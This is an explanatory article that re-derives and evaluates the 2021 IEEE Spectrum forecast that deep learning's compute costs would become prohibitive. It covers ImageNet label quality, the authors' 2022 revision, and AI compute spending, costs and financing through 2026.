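# The 2021 forecast "Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns" and what happened by 2026

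## What the 2021 article predicted and how it was calculated

*Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, a 2021 article in IEEE Spectrum, argues that each further gain in deep learning's accuracy takes so much more computing than the last that continuing this way will become unaffordable and environmentally ruinous. Deep learning, the technique behind most current AI systems, adjusts a very large number of internal values (parameters) in a neural network until its outputs fit a set of example data. The article's best-known estimate is that an image recognition system that gets 5 percent of pictures wrong would cost $100 billion and produce as much carbon dioxide as New York City emits in a month.

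Neil Thompson, Kristjan Greenewald, Keeheon Lee and Gabriel Manso wrote the article, which the magazine put online on 24 September 2021 and printed in its October issue. Thompson and Manso worked at MIT's computer science laboratory, Greenewald at a laboratory that MIT runs with IBM, and Lee at Yonsei University in Seoul. The article popularized their July 2020 preprint, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, for which they had gone through 1,058 research papers on five tasks: image classification, object detection (locating the objects in a picture), question answering, named-entity recognition (picking out the names of people, places and organizations in a text) and machine translation. The article covers only image classification in detail. The calculations behind the $100 billion figure are in the preprint and its supplement.

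### The units and the test

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step in a computer. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run, the single process that produces a finished model. It excludes experiments beforehand and use of the model afterwards. The authors mostly worked in gigaflops, or billions of FLOP, so the article puts the requirement for 5 percent error at 10¹⁹ billion operations, which is 10²⁸ FLOP. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP to train, according to OpenAI's paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The hypothetical image system would need about 30,000 times as much.

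The test is ImageNet, in which a model assigns each photograph to one of 1,000 classes. The photographs come from Flickr and search engines, and online workers supplied the official labels, some of which are wrong (researchers call this label noise). Top-1 error, the measure used in the forecast, is the share of test images for which the model's first choice differs from the official label. Top-5 error counts a miss only when the official label is not among the model's five best guesses. Measured by top-5 error, the best system in the preprint's data, Noisy Student, had already reached the target in 2020, with an error of 1.3 percent. The projection starts from Noisy Student's top-1 error, which was about 11.5 percent.

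### The theoretical minimum

The theory starts from a statistical rule that the typical error (strictly, the root mean squared error) of a model trained on n data points can shrink no faster than 1/√n. Halving the error therefore takes at least four times the data, and reducing it by a factor of k takes at least k² times the data.

Deep learning adds a second cost. Its models are overparameterized, meaning that they have more parameters than there are data points to learn from. Noisy Student had 480 million parameters for 1.2 million labeled images. For a model to stay overparameterized as the data grow, its parameters have to grow in step. The arithmetic in training is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of data points, so the whole argument fits in three lines:

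- data: k² times as much
- parameters: k² times as many
- training compute: k² × k² = k⁴ times as much

A tenfold improvement thus takes at least 10,000 times the compute.

Thompson and colleagues used a simulation to explain why people use deep learning despite its inefficiency. They set up a prediction problem with 1,000 candidate variables, of which only 10 mattered. A model restricted in advance to the right 10 needed 15 observations to reach a certain accuracy, while a model with all 1,000 needed 1,500. Regularization, here a penalty that pushes useless parameters toward zero, reduced the number to 175, though it saved far less computing. They also tried an "expert" model with nine of the right variables and one wrong one. It learned quickly and then stopped improving, and with enough data the flexible model overtook it. On this account, deep learning wins because nobody has to know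 beforehand which variables matter, but it needs more computing as a result.

The fourth power is a rough lower bound, and the preprint uses the phrase "back-of-the-envelope". The derivation holds for root mean squared error, but ImageNet scores are shares of wrong answers. The authors applied the result to ImageNet by analogy, reasoning that both measures average an error over many data points.

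### The ninth power

To estimate how much compute better accuracy had required in practice, "Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns" plotted the error of published ImageNet models against their compute, with both axes logarithmic, and fitted a straight line. A straight line on such a chart is a power law, so cutting the error by a factor of f takes f^k times as much compute, where the exponent k is 1 divided by the steepness of the line.

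The slope was −0.11, so ten times the compute was associated with an error about 22 percent lower. Inverting the slope gives an exponent of roughly 9 (1/0.11), so halving the error takes 2⁹ = 512 times the compute, which the article gives as "more than 500 times".

The article understates the uncertainty in this estimate. The 95 percent confidence interval for the exponent runs from 7 to 13.9, so halving the error could take anywhere from 128 to about 15,000 times as much compute. Compute explained 43 percent of the variance in performance. Very few of the 1,058 papers initially considered reported how much computing they had used, so the regression covers only 51 models. It also uses compute per network pass (the arithmetic for running the network once) rather than the total for training.

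The supplement contains several checks. Fitting only the most efficient models gave an exponent of 11. Another version added the year as a variable to stand in for algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same performance with less compute. The dependence on compute stayed the same, the variance explained rose to 55 percent, and three years of better methods had the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute. The authors were wary of this last result and suspected that it might apply less at the cutting edge. At that rate, better methods would cut the compute needed for any given error nearly fiftyfold between 2020 and 2025, and the forecast does not account for this.

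The article's main example suggests that chips did not improve fast enough to absorb ninth-power growth in computing. AlexNet, the network whose victory in the 2012 ImageNet competition began the deep learning boom, trained for five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs). By 2018 NASNet-A had halved AlexNet's error with more than 1,000 times the computing, and Thompson and colleagues credited better hardware with only a factor of six. The remaining factor of 170 or so came from using more processors or running them for longer. Noisy Student, a year later, used about 1,000 of Google's specialized chips for six days. The core of the article's economic argument is that costs rise in proportion when computing grows through more processors or longer runs.

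The other tasks had less data, and their exponents were mostly higher. The exponent for question answering was 7.7. For object detection, named-entity recognition and English-to-French machine translation, it was around 50, which means that even a 1.1-fold improvement takes more than 100 times the compute. An exponent that high suggests that extra compute hardly helped.

"Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns" described the gap between the fourth power in theory and the ninth power in practice as somewhat encouraging, because it might mean that large algorithmic improvements had yet to be found.

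### How 5 percent error came to cost $100 billion

The preprint gives its projections in whole powers of ten. Going from 11.5 to 5 percent error would take 10⁵ times more compute, for a total of 10¹⁹ gigaflops. The article repeats that total shortly after explaining the ninth power.

The error has to fall by a factor of 11.5/5 = 2.3, and 2.3⁹ is only about 1,800, far short of 100,000. A rise of 100,000 times requires an exponent of about 14. The table shows how strongly the projected price depends on the exponent. Its prices assume that the 2020 system cost $1 million, as the published figures imply ($100 billion divided by 100,000).

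| Power law exponent | Origin | Extra compute, 11.5 to 5 percent error | Implied price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | theoretical minimum | 28 times | $28 million |
| 9 | regression on compute per network pass | 1,800 times | $1.8 billion |
| 14 | regression on hardware burden | 116,000 times | $116 billion |

The 14 comes from a second ImageNet regression in the preprint. Many papers don't report the number of operations but do report their hardware and training time, so Thompson and colleagues also estimated training compute by multiplying the number of processors by their speed and the training time. They called this estimate the hardware burden. The slope of the regression against hardware burden was −0.07, and 1/0.07 is about 14.

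That the $100 billion rests on this second regression is a reconstruction, since the article quotes only the ninth power. The supplement bears it out. The ninth-power regression expresses compute relative to AlexNet, so it cannot produce a total in FLOP without further assumptions, whereas the hardware burden is a total already. The supplement's equation for it is

log₁₀(error) = 0.10 − 0.07 × log₁₀(hardware burden in gigaflops).

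For an error of 0.05, this gives 10²⁰ gigaflops, ten times the published figure, but the result is very sensitive to the coefficients, which are rounded to two decimal places. A slope of 0.073, which also rounds to 0.07, gives 1.6 × 10¹⁹ gigaflops.

The authors' alternative projection, in which compute rises exponentially as performance improves, provides a further check. Its published figures are about 10²⁷ gigaflops for 5 percent error and 10¹²⁰ for 1 percent, and the supplement's exponential equation for hardware burden gives 6 × 10²⁷ and 5 × 10¹¹⁹. The factor of 100,000 could also come from an exponent of 13.9, the top of the confidence interval for the ninth power, but that would not explain why the totals also match.

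If the reconstruction is right, the most quoted number in the article rests on 13 models. That is how many the hardware regression for ImageNet contains, and it explains 45 percent of the variance among them. The test statistics in the supplement imply a 95 percent interval for the exponent of roughly 8 to 50. At 8, the step to 5 percent error takes about 800 times more compute; at 50, it takes 10¹⁸ times more. The $100 billion sits inside an enormous range, and the better-supported of the two ImageNet regressions would have put the price near $2 billion. (In their 2022 revision of the preprint, Thompson and colleagues themselves arrived at about $1 billion.)

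"Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns" relied on *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019), a University of Massachusetts Amherst study, to convert compute into dollars and carbon emissions. The study measured the power that processors drew while training language models, multiplied it by the training time, and added 58 percent for cooling and other overhead. It then applied the US average of 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, regardless of a data center's power source. It calculated the dollar cost from the hourly rates that cloud computing companies charged.

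One of their cases, the training of Google's language model BERT, allows a rough check of the projections. Training on 64 Nvidia V100 processors took 79 hours, cost between $3,751 and $12,571 in rent and emitted 1,438 pounds of carbon dioxide. At the V100's rated speed of about 15 trillion operations a second, that is about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Scaled up to 10²⁸ FLOP, the lower rent becomes about $140 billion and the emissions about 5 × 10¹⁰ pounds. The first is close to the published projection of $10¹¹, and the second is about five times the published 10¹⁰ pounds (about 4.5 million tonnes). Both projections assume the hardware and prices of the time, with no saving from cheaper chips by 2025.

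### What the authors expected to happen

The year 2025 comes from a chart in the article. Its upper panel shows the best ImageNet error for each year and extends the trend, which reaches 5 percent in 2025. According to the caption, recent gains "might suggest" such an error level by then. This date assumes that nothing impedes the trend. The lower panel plots error against computing and emissions to show the obstacles.

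Thompson and colleagues asked in the article whether it was reasonable to extrapolate over so many orders of magnitude, and answered "Yes and no." They wrote that it would be unreasonable for anyone who believed researchers would follow the curve to its end, which they did not. In their 2020 summary of the preprint for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, they had already presented the projections as a measure of how large the gains in efficiency would have to be. They also wrote there, more bluntly, that on current trends it "will be impossible for deep learning to hit these benchmarks."

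The prediction was therefore conditional. The article predicted that costs would soon become prohibitive on the existing path, and that researchers would then either find more efficient methods or give up on the problems and let progress languish. It did not forecast a $100 billion training run, in 2025 or at any other time, or deny that a model could reach 5 percent error by some cheaper route. The prediction is hard to refute because both greater efficiency and stagnation would fit it, and because the article sets no sum above which spending counts as unsustainable. Events could most easily contradict the claim about willingness to pay, because developers might keep buying more compute.

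The authors thought the strain was already showing and gave four examples. The first was GPT-3, which they said cost more than $4 million to train. (MIT's *Shrinking Deep Learning’s Carbon Footprint*, which quotes Thompson calling the trend "unsustainable", puts the cost at $4.6 million or more.) The article accurately reports that OpenAI's researchers made a mistake and left it uncorrected because of the cost of training. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the bug was in the filter meant to remove test questions from the training text. The model still worked, but the bug cast doubt on some of its test scores, and the researchers analyzed the effect on these instead of paying for a second run. In the same paper, they discussed the suggestion that ever larger models were not the way forward, but called continued scaling "still promising".

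The second case was the system that DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, trained to master the board game Go at an estimated cost of $35 million. The estimate comes from a blog post, *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), which calculated what an outsider would pay to repeat the 40-day experiment at Google's public rental price of $6.50 per chip-hour. DeepMind used its parent company's chips, and the post warns that the rental price probably includes a healthy profit margin. The figure is therefore stronger evidence that universities could not afford such work than that the cost strained Google.

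In the third case, also from DeepMind, researchers designing a system for the video game StarCraft II chose not to try several designs for an important component because training each would have cost too much. In the last case, a large European supermarket chain, which the article does not name, dropped a deep learning system that had markedly improved its sales predictions because executives judged the cost of training and running it too high. Of the four cases, only the supermarket's involved abandoning deep learning. OpenAI and DeepMind saved money on retraining and experiments while building some of the largest systems of their day.

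The authors saw a precedent in Frank Rosenblatt, who designed the first artificial neural network in 1958 and recognized that its demands would soon overwhelm the computers of the time. Much of the academic work on neural networks stopped until the hardware caught up decades later. The article reviews the remedies available in 2021, from specialized chips to smaller networks, and finds none sufficient so far. The authors wrote that a "clever breakthrough" in methods or hardware might still rescue deep learning, but that otherwise "the pendulum will likely swing back" toward systems in which human experts identify what there is to learn.

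## Criticism, the authors' revision and the fate of the ImageNet target

Critics objected first to the forecast's method and later to its conclusion. In July 2020, the month the preprint appeared, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, complained that Thompson and colleagues had ignored the controlled experiments on scaling. In these experiments, researchers train one type of network at many sizes and fit a scaling law, a formula for how error falls as compute, data or model size grows. The preprint instead used results from other researchers' papers, whose models differed in design, data and date as well as compute.

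The complaint about omissions was accurate. The 2020 bibliography contains neither *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) nor OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which had come out six months earlier.

Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University and Stephen Hanson of Rutgers University called the magazine article misleading in AIhub's *Are deep learning's returns diminishing?* (2021), a discussion among four researchers. Dietterich took the article to mean that nobody used specialized chips, whereas Google ran all its computing on its own tensor processing units (TPUs) and would have paid at least ten times more with ordinary GPUs. In the preprint, Thompson and colleagues had treated TPUs as mainstream hardware. Hanson thought it far too early to predict another "AI winter", a collapse of interest in the field, because costs would fall and people were learning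 to make networks smaller.

Dietterich nevertheless agreed with the central observation that applying a lot of computation had achieved the easy gains but was now "definitely hitting diminishing returns". He thought the field lacked a theory of why overparameterized networks work, and that without one nobody could tell which computation was redundant. He expected the theory to come, and said he would be amazed if researchers were still spending such sums ten years later.

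### The authors' reply

In July 2022, Thompson and colleagues posted a revised preprint with a new section on other scaling studies. They argued that an experiment on one family of models shows only how that family behaves, while data from the whole field also reflect other researchers' innovations.

They also argued that many experiments measure scaling in the wrong direction. Scaling up shows how much the best available performance improves with more compute, whereas scaling down shows how much a good model deteriorates with less. Rapid deterioration produces a steep line that looks like good scaling. In their extreme example, a model that became useless after losing a single FLOP of training would appear to scale extremely well.

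Their real example was NASNet. Its published results at different sizes imply an exponent of 5.3, so halving the error would take about 40 times the compute. If that held at larger sizes, a NASNet with as much compute as XCiT-L24, one of the largest vision models, would have had an error of 6.85 percent, more than two points better than any existing system. No such NASNet had appeared, but this is only weak evidence that the trend would not have held, since researchers may have moved on to other designs. EfficientNet, a family of models that stayed near the best results at every size, had an exponent of 12.3, almost the same as the field's 12.2.

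The reply works well against slopes that come from a few sizes of one design, but less well against experiments that deliberately scale up. In *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues trained vision transformers (ViTs), networks that process an image as a sequence of small patches. The networks had 5 million to 2 billion parameters and were trained on up to three billion images. The largest, ViT-G/14, set an ImageNet record of 90.45 percent accuracy. The paper came out three months before the IEEE Spectrum article and used the same test, but the revision's table of scaling studies omits it.

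Pooling the whole field also distorts the estimate of compute's effect. When Thompson and colleagues added the year to their regression in the revision, the exponent rose from 12.1 to 15.5, because the simpler version had counted some gains from better methods as gains from compute.

### The 2022 revision

The revision draws on 1,527 papers, nearly 50 percent more than in 2020. The main ImageNet regression grew from 51 models to 80, and the share of the variance in performance explained by compute rose from 43 to 71 percent. The exponent rose from 9 to about 12, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 10.6 to 14.1, so halving the error would take more than 4,000 times the compute. The revision also measures compute as all the operations in training instead of compute per network pass, but this does not explain the rise, because the field's exponent in the comparison with EfficientNet is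 12.2 under the old measure.

The projected computation for the 5 percent target fell from 10²⁸ to 10²⁶ FLOP, even though a higher exponent should have made the target more expensive. The projected cost fell from $100 billion to $1 billion, and emissions from 10¹⁰ to 10⁸ pounds of carbon dioxide, or about 45,000 tonnes.

The authors projected that 567 times more compute would be enough to reach 5 percent error. This matches the separate regression on hardware burden, whose exponent had dropped from about 14 to 10.8. The best error had also improved, from 11.5 to 9 percent. Going from 9 to 5 percent is a reduction by a factor of 1.8, and 1.8^10.8 is about 570.

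Most of the change comes from the better starting point. At the old exponent of 14, cutting the error from 11.5 to 5 percent takes 116,000 times more compute, while cutting it from 9 to 5 percent takes about 3,700 times more. The lower exponent reduces 3,700 to 570. Both versions put the compute for the best error at the time at about 10²³ FLOP, so within two years the field had covered a good part of the distance to 5 percent at roughly the same estimated compute. The figures are whole powers of ten, however, which could hide a severalfold increase.

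The new hardware regression is much better supported than the old one, with 104 observations instead of 13, apparently because the authors pooled models with a known hardware burden and models whose operations they could count. The confidence interval for the exponent runs from 9.5 to 12.3, so the step to 5 percent takes about 270 to 1,400 times more compute. The choice of formula affects the estimate far more than this uncertainty does. The authors' alternative exponential formula fitted the data about equally well but gave a cost of $100 trillion.

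The authors revised the cost but barely changed their conclusion, still writing that deep learning could not reach the targets without substantial gains in efficiency. However, a large technology company can afford $1 billion, and some language models have since taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

Projections for the other tasks changed even more.

| Target | Exponent, 2020 | Exponent, 2022 | FLOP, 2020 | FLOP, 2022 |
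|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 5 percent error | 14 | 10.8 | 10²⁸ | 10²⁶ |
| MS COCO (object detection), 30 percent error | about 50 | 16 | 10³² | 10²³ |
| SQuAD 1.1 (question answering), 2 percent error | 7.7 | 10.5 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁹ |
| CoNLL 2003 (named-entity recognition), 2 percent error | about 50 | 37 | 10⁵² | 10³⁹ |

For MS COCO, the projected cost fell from a quadrillion dollars to about $1 million. The starting error had improved from 46.7 to 38.7 percent, but most of the drop in cost came from the lower exponent. The authors had fitted the first exponent to 33 models and the second to 20.

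For SQuAD, where a model answers questions about Wikipedia articles, the projected cost rose from $10 million to $1 trillion, probably because the authors changed the metric. In 2020 they used the F1 score, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the reference, and in 2022 they required an exact match. This doubled the "current" error from 4.6 to 9.4 percent, although the best exact-match score had risen from 89.9 to 90.6 percent. The new target of 98 percent also looks doubtful. According to the 2020 supplement, people match the reference answers exactly only 82 percent of the time, so a model that met the target would have to reproduce the annotators' choice of words far better than another person can.

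In two years, the same authors lowered their estimate of the MS COCO requirement by a factor of a billion and raised their estimate of the SQuAD requirement by a factor of 100,000. Figures that change this much are of little use for estimating cost.

### ImageNet after 2021

The article's trend line reached the 5 percent target in 2025, but actual top-1 error on the original labels, the measure the article used, has stayed well above it. *CoCa* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported 91.0 percent accuracy, or 9.0 percent error, for a model trained on images paired with text and then on ImageNet. Later gains have been small. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models, and the most accurate, EVA-02, had an error of 8.7 percent on the original labels. That figure excludes images that show none of the 1,000 classes, which probably makes EVA-02 look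 slightly better compared with CoCa.

Developers spent their money on general systems rather than dedicated image systems. According to the research group Epoch AI, the largest vision and language models used similar amounts of training compute before 2020, but standalone vision models then fell behind and never caught up. The largest models became multimodal, handling images along with text. These general systems are not especially good at ImageNet. In the comparison by Volkov and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had an error of 27 percent on the original labels. The claim that a dedicated image system with 5 percent error would cost $1 billion, or $100 billion, therefore remains largely untested.

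With more forgiving scoring, models were already past 95 percent accuracy within a year of the article. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) studied 20,000 ImageNet photographs for which earlier researchers had recorded every valid label they could find. ViT-3B, a vision transformer with 3 billion parameters, had a top-1 accuracy of 89.5 percent on the full test and 96.3 percent when any valid label counted. Five reviewers then checked the 676 answers still marked wrong. One was "taxi" for a yellow car with no taxi sign. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis and found that the model was right.

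The panel decided that 298 of the 676 answers were correct, were unclear or had been marked against a faulty official label. This raised ViT-3B's accuracy to 97.9 percent. Greedy Soups, a model made by averaging several trained versions of a network, reached 98.6 percent after the same review. On a subset of 1,000 images, both models did better than the best human labeler, who scored 97.4 percent. The human was slightly more accurate than the models on objects, as opposed to animals and other organisms.

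The reviewers rated about 40 percent of ViT-3B's remaining errors as "major", meaning that a person who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong. In 2023, Peychev, Müller and colleagues automated this kind of analysis and applied it to 962 models in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*. They found that missing labels explained up to 60 percent of a model's top-1 errors, and that the share of severe failures dropped quickly as accuracy rose.

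The models that passed 95 percent used far less compute than either projection. Vasudevan and colleagues do not report ViT-3B's training compute, but it can be roughly estimated from the model's size. At six operations per parameter for each of the 256 patches in an image, one pass through its three billion training images takes about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 7,000 passes. The largest training budgets of Zhai and colleagues exceeded 10,000 days on a single TPU core, or about 5 × 10²² FLOP at the chip's rated speed.

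### What the labels can measure

Volkov and colleagues had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, with suggestions from AI models. They called the new version ReImageNet. They found that about 12 percent of the original labels are wrong, including those of the 3.8 percent of images that contain no ImageNet class. They also found that 33.3 percent of the images have several valid labels. The official label often reflects the search term that originally retrieved the picture, and may not name the most prominent object.

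This undermines the forecast's formula. A power law without a floor implies that enough compute can bring the error as close to zero as anyone likes. Zhai and colleagues found that their results leveled off, and described them with

error = a × (compute + d)^(−b) + c

where c is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. (The d allows for the fact that even a trivial model gets some answers right.) If c is above 5 percent, no amount of money buys 5 percent error. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) supports the use of a floor. Formulas with one predicted the scores of larger models more accurately than formulas without. For the largest model, the formula with a floor predicted about 80 percent and the one without predicted 82.5 percent, while the actual score was 79.4 percent.

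Leaving out the floor can also make compute look less effective than it is. Suppose the floor is 8 percent and halving the error above it takes 16 times the compute, as in the authors' theoretical minimum. Going from 12 to 10 percent then takes 16 times the compute. Without a floor, a power law fitted to those two points has an exponent of 15 instead of 4, because total error fell by only a sixth. Some of the steepness in the ImageNet regressions may therefore come from the test's labels rather than from deep learning.

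The lowest achievable error is hard to estimate because models can learn to match wrong labels. If 12 percent of the labels are wrong, a model that always named the right object would have an error of at least 12 percent, yet CoCa's was 9 percent. Models learn the quirks of the training labels, and the test labels have many of the same ones. Peychev and colleagues note that more accurate models use labeling biases to pick the official answer from among equivalent classes.

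ReImageNet provides more direct evidence. About 4,150 images contain a valid class that differs from the official label. The published accuracies imply that EVA-02 gave the rejected official label for at least a third of these images, while a random guess would match it one time in 1,000. Some of the rejected labels may have been right, since the annotators were not experts on animal species. General models, which depend less on ImageNet's own labels, gained most from the correction. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose by 5.1 points and EVA-02's by 0.05.

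Quirks in ImageNet's labels can also lower a model's score. Vasudevan and colleagues found that 797 validation images also appear in the training set, each with a different label. ViT-3B scored 42.5 percent on these images by the original labels, but 93.4 percent when any valid label counted.

Scores that accept any valid label are lenient, since a model shown a desk with a keyboard, a mouse and a telephone can name any of them and be right. The review by Vasudevan and colleagues also favored the models, as they acknowledge, because the panel checked only answers that had been counted as mistakes and so missed cases where a model agreed with a wrong official label. Volkov and colleagues relabeled every image, and the best model's accuracy barely changed. They also devised a stricter test using parts of photographs, each containing a single labeled object. EVA-02 did much worse on these, but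 it had been trained on whole images.

Whether anyone has reached 5 percent error thus depends on the scoring.

| Model | Error, original labels | Error, other scoring | Other scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-3B | 10.5 percent | 2.1 percent | any valid label, after review of mistakes |
| Greedy Soups | 9.1 percent | 1.4 percent | any valid label, after review of mistakes |
| EVA-02 | 8.7 percent | 8.6 percent | any valid label, all images relabeled |
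| EVA-02 | 8.7 percent | 22.2 percent | parts of images with one object |
| EVA-02 | 8.7 percent | 3.1 percent | images with one class and an undisputed label |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 10.2 percent | 4.0 percent | images with one class and an undisputed label |

Errors on the undisputed images in the last two rows are closest to what a reader of the article would have understood as getting a picture wrong, although these images are probably easier than average. The 2020 projection started from Noisy Student, and the network behind that system, EfficientNet-L2, already had an error rate below 5 percent on these images.

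## Computing power, spending and emissions from 2022 to 2026

Developers kept scaling up despite the cost, but they spent the money on language models instead of image classifiers. The training compute of the largest language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold over the whole period, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates updated in November 2026. Training costs grew more slowly, at 3.5-fold a year, because AI chips became better value. Since 2023, their performance per dollar has risen 49 percent a year.

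These figures support the article's account of where growth in compute comes from. Cheaper computing accounts for a factor of only about 1.4 in the fivefold yearly increase. On a logarithmic scale, that is a little over a fifth of the growth, close to the roughly one quarter that better hardware supplied between AlexNet and NASNet-A. "Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns" was right that costs would keep rising with compute, but developers kept paying them for much longer than it led readers to expect.

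### The largest runs and the price of a FLOP

The largest training run with a public estimate produced Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is five times what the 2022 revision projected for 5 percent error on ImageNet, and one-twentieth of the original projection. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

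The comparison also mixes two measures. The ImageNet projections are probably in hardware burden, which counts operations as if processors always ran at full speed. Training Grok 4 took about 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so its hardware burden was about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or one-eleventh of the original projection.

Larger runs have probably taken place since, but the leading companies disclose little about their models, and Epoch AI has little data on them after early 2025. If the fivefold trend has continued from Grok 4, the largest run is now around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and would reach 10²⁸ in spring 2027.

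The hardware for a run of 10²⁸ FLOP already exists. Colossus 2, xAI's data center in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. It would need about eleven weeks for the run at its rated speed, or four to five months at the lower speed that the Grok 4 estimates imply. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who waited could start later with better chips and methods and get a better result. Training times have grown by a factor of 1.4 a year and should reach this limit around 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so developers would then need to add chips faster to maintain that growth.

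Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million. It first multiplied the chip-hours by a rental price of roughly $2 an hour. It then got about the same figure by pricing the share of the chips' useful life that the run used and adding the cost of electricity. Electricity accounts for only about 5 to 13 percent of the total at the prices Epoch AI assumed, so a developer has little financial reason to save energy for its own sake.

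Both versions of the preprint implied a price of $10 million per 10²⁴ FLOP. Training Grok 4 cost about $1 million per 10²⁴ FLOP. At Grok 4's rate, the article's 10²⁸ FLOP would cost about $10 billion instead of $100 billion, and the revision's 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $100 million instead of $1 billion. Chips have improved since Grok 4, but tight supply raised the rental price of a chip-hour by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, so $10 billion is still a reasonable figure.

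Spending on single runs may no longer be growing by 3.5 times a year. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, tracks the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026. The record was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Growth of 3.5 times a year would have raised the record about sixtyfold. Secrecy may explain the shortfall, since the record leaves out runs whose cost nobody can estimate. Companies may also have moved money from their largest runs to experiments and to serving users.

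### Why capital expenditure is not the price of a run

Total investment in computing has far outgrown the article's $100 billion. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows capital expenditure by hyperscalers, the largest operators of data centers, rising from $131 billion in 2021 to $416 billion in 2025. It gives $777 billion for 2026, which must be partly a forecast because the year is not over. The Next Web (2026) reported that Wall Street's consensus for 2026 rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

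These sums are not the price of a training run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of building and equipping a one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion, and such a center then serves many training runs and millions of users for years. The $490 million for Grok 4's training run is a little over 1 percent of that. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), some of the money also goes to maintenance, and some to leases and power contracts for capacity that will only open later.

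Much of the world's AI computing equipment never trains a leading model. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together accounted for only 20 to 30 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. With the leading AI laboratories inside Google and Meta included, the total is probably still below half. Some of the rest goes to systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see, and to models for audio, biology and robotics.

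The AI companies' compute bills are a closer comparison. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. That quarter's spending would buy about 10²⁸ FLOP at Grok 4's price per FLOP. OpenAI spent a reported $16 billion on compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. At the latest rates, the two companies together spend about $90 billion a year.

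These bills cover experiments and answers to users as well as final training runs, which are a small part of the total. In a study by Jacob Morrison, Noah Smith and Emma Strubell, described in *A Full Accounting of Models' GPU Use*, development took 82 percent of the processor-hours for one family of openly available models. If the same share held for Grok 4, the whole project would have cost about $2.7 billion. That is only an illustration, but Epoch AI also finds that companies use many times as much compute on experiments and abandoned models as on final runs. The 2021 article's figures exclude this work, so they understate the cost of developing a new system.

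### Can the spending continue?

Rapid revenue growth suggests that spending on compute can continue to grow. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion in May. Its compute bill in the third quarter ran at close to $40 billion a year, so revenue at the May level would have covered it, though not necessarily salaries and other costs. For 2025, however, Epoch AI cites an "optimistic" company projection, made that December, of a $5.2 billion loss on revenue of $4.5 billion, before interest, taxes and the declining value of its assets. Investors have been willing to cover such losses, and Epoch AI concluded in an August 2026 analysis of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in compute.

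The companies that build the data centers have less room to increase their spending. Epoch AI compared the capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment. From 2023 to early 2026, capital expenditure grew by about 70 percent a year and cash flow by 23 percent. On those trends, capital expenditure would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, after which the five companies as a group would have to draw on reserves, borrow or sell shares to keep increasing their investment. Oracle had already passed that point, while Microsoft would not reach it until 2028.

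The spending had already strained some of the companies' finances. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, fell to $1.2 billion in the twelve months to March 2026 from about $26 billion a year earlier, even though its operating cash flow rose by 30 percent. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder. All five companies were still profitable, but accounting rules spread the cost of a data center over its working life, so most of the cost of recent construction has yet to reduce reported earnings.

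Growth in the supply of chips has also slowed. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Because computing power per dollar improves by 49 percent a year, this implies that spending on chips is growing by almost 70 percent a year, about as fast as total capital expenditure.

Epoch AI argues that the world's stock of AI compute is growing too slowly to support the leading companies' growth for long. OpenAI has roughly quadrupled its compute each year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. This is possible only because the leading companies are taking a larger share of the total. At these rates, two companies that together started with 20 percent would have about 80 percent within five years, and after that they could grow hardly faster than the total. To keep quadrupling compute, the industry would have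 to more than double its capital expenditure every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth, and concludes that the scaling of compute "is not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon".

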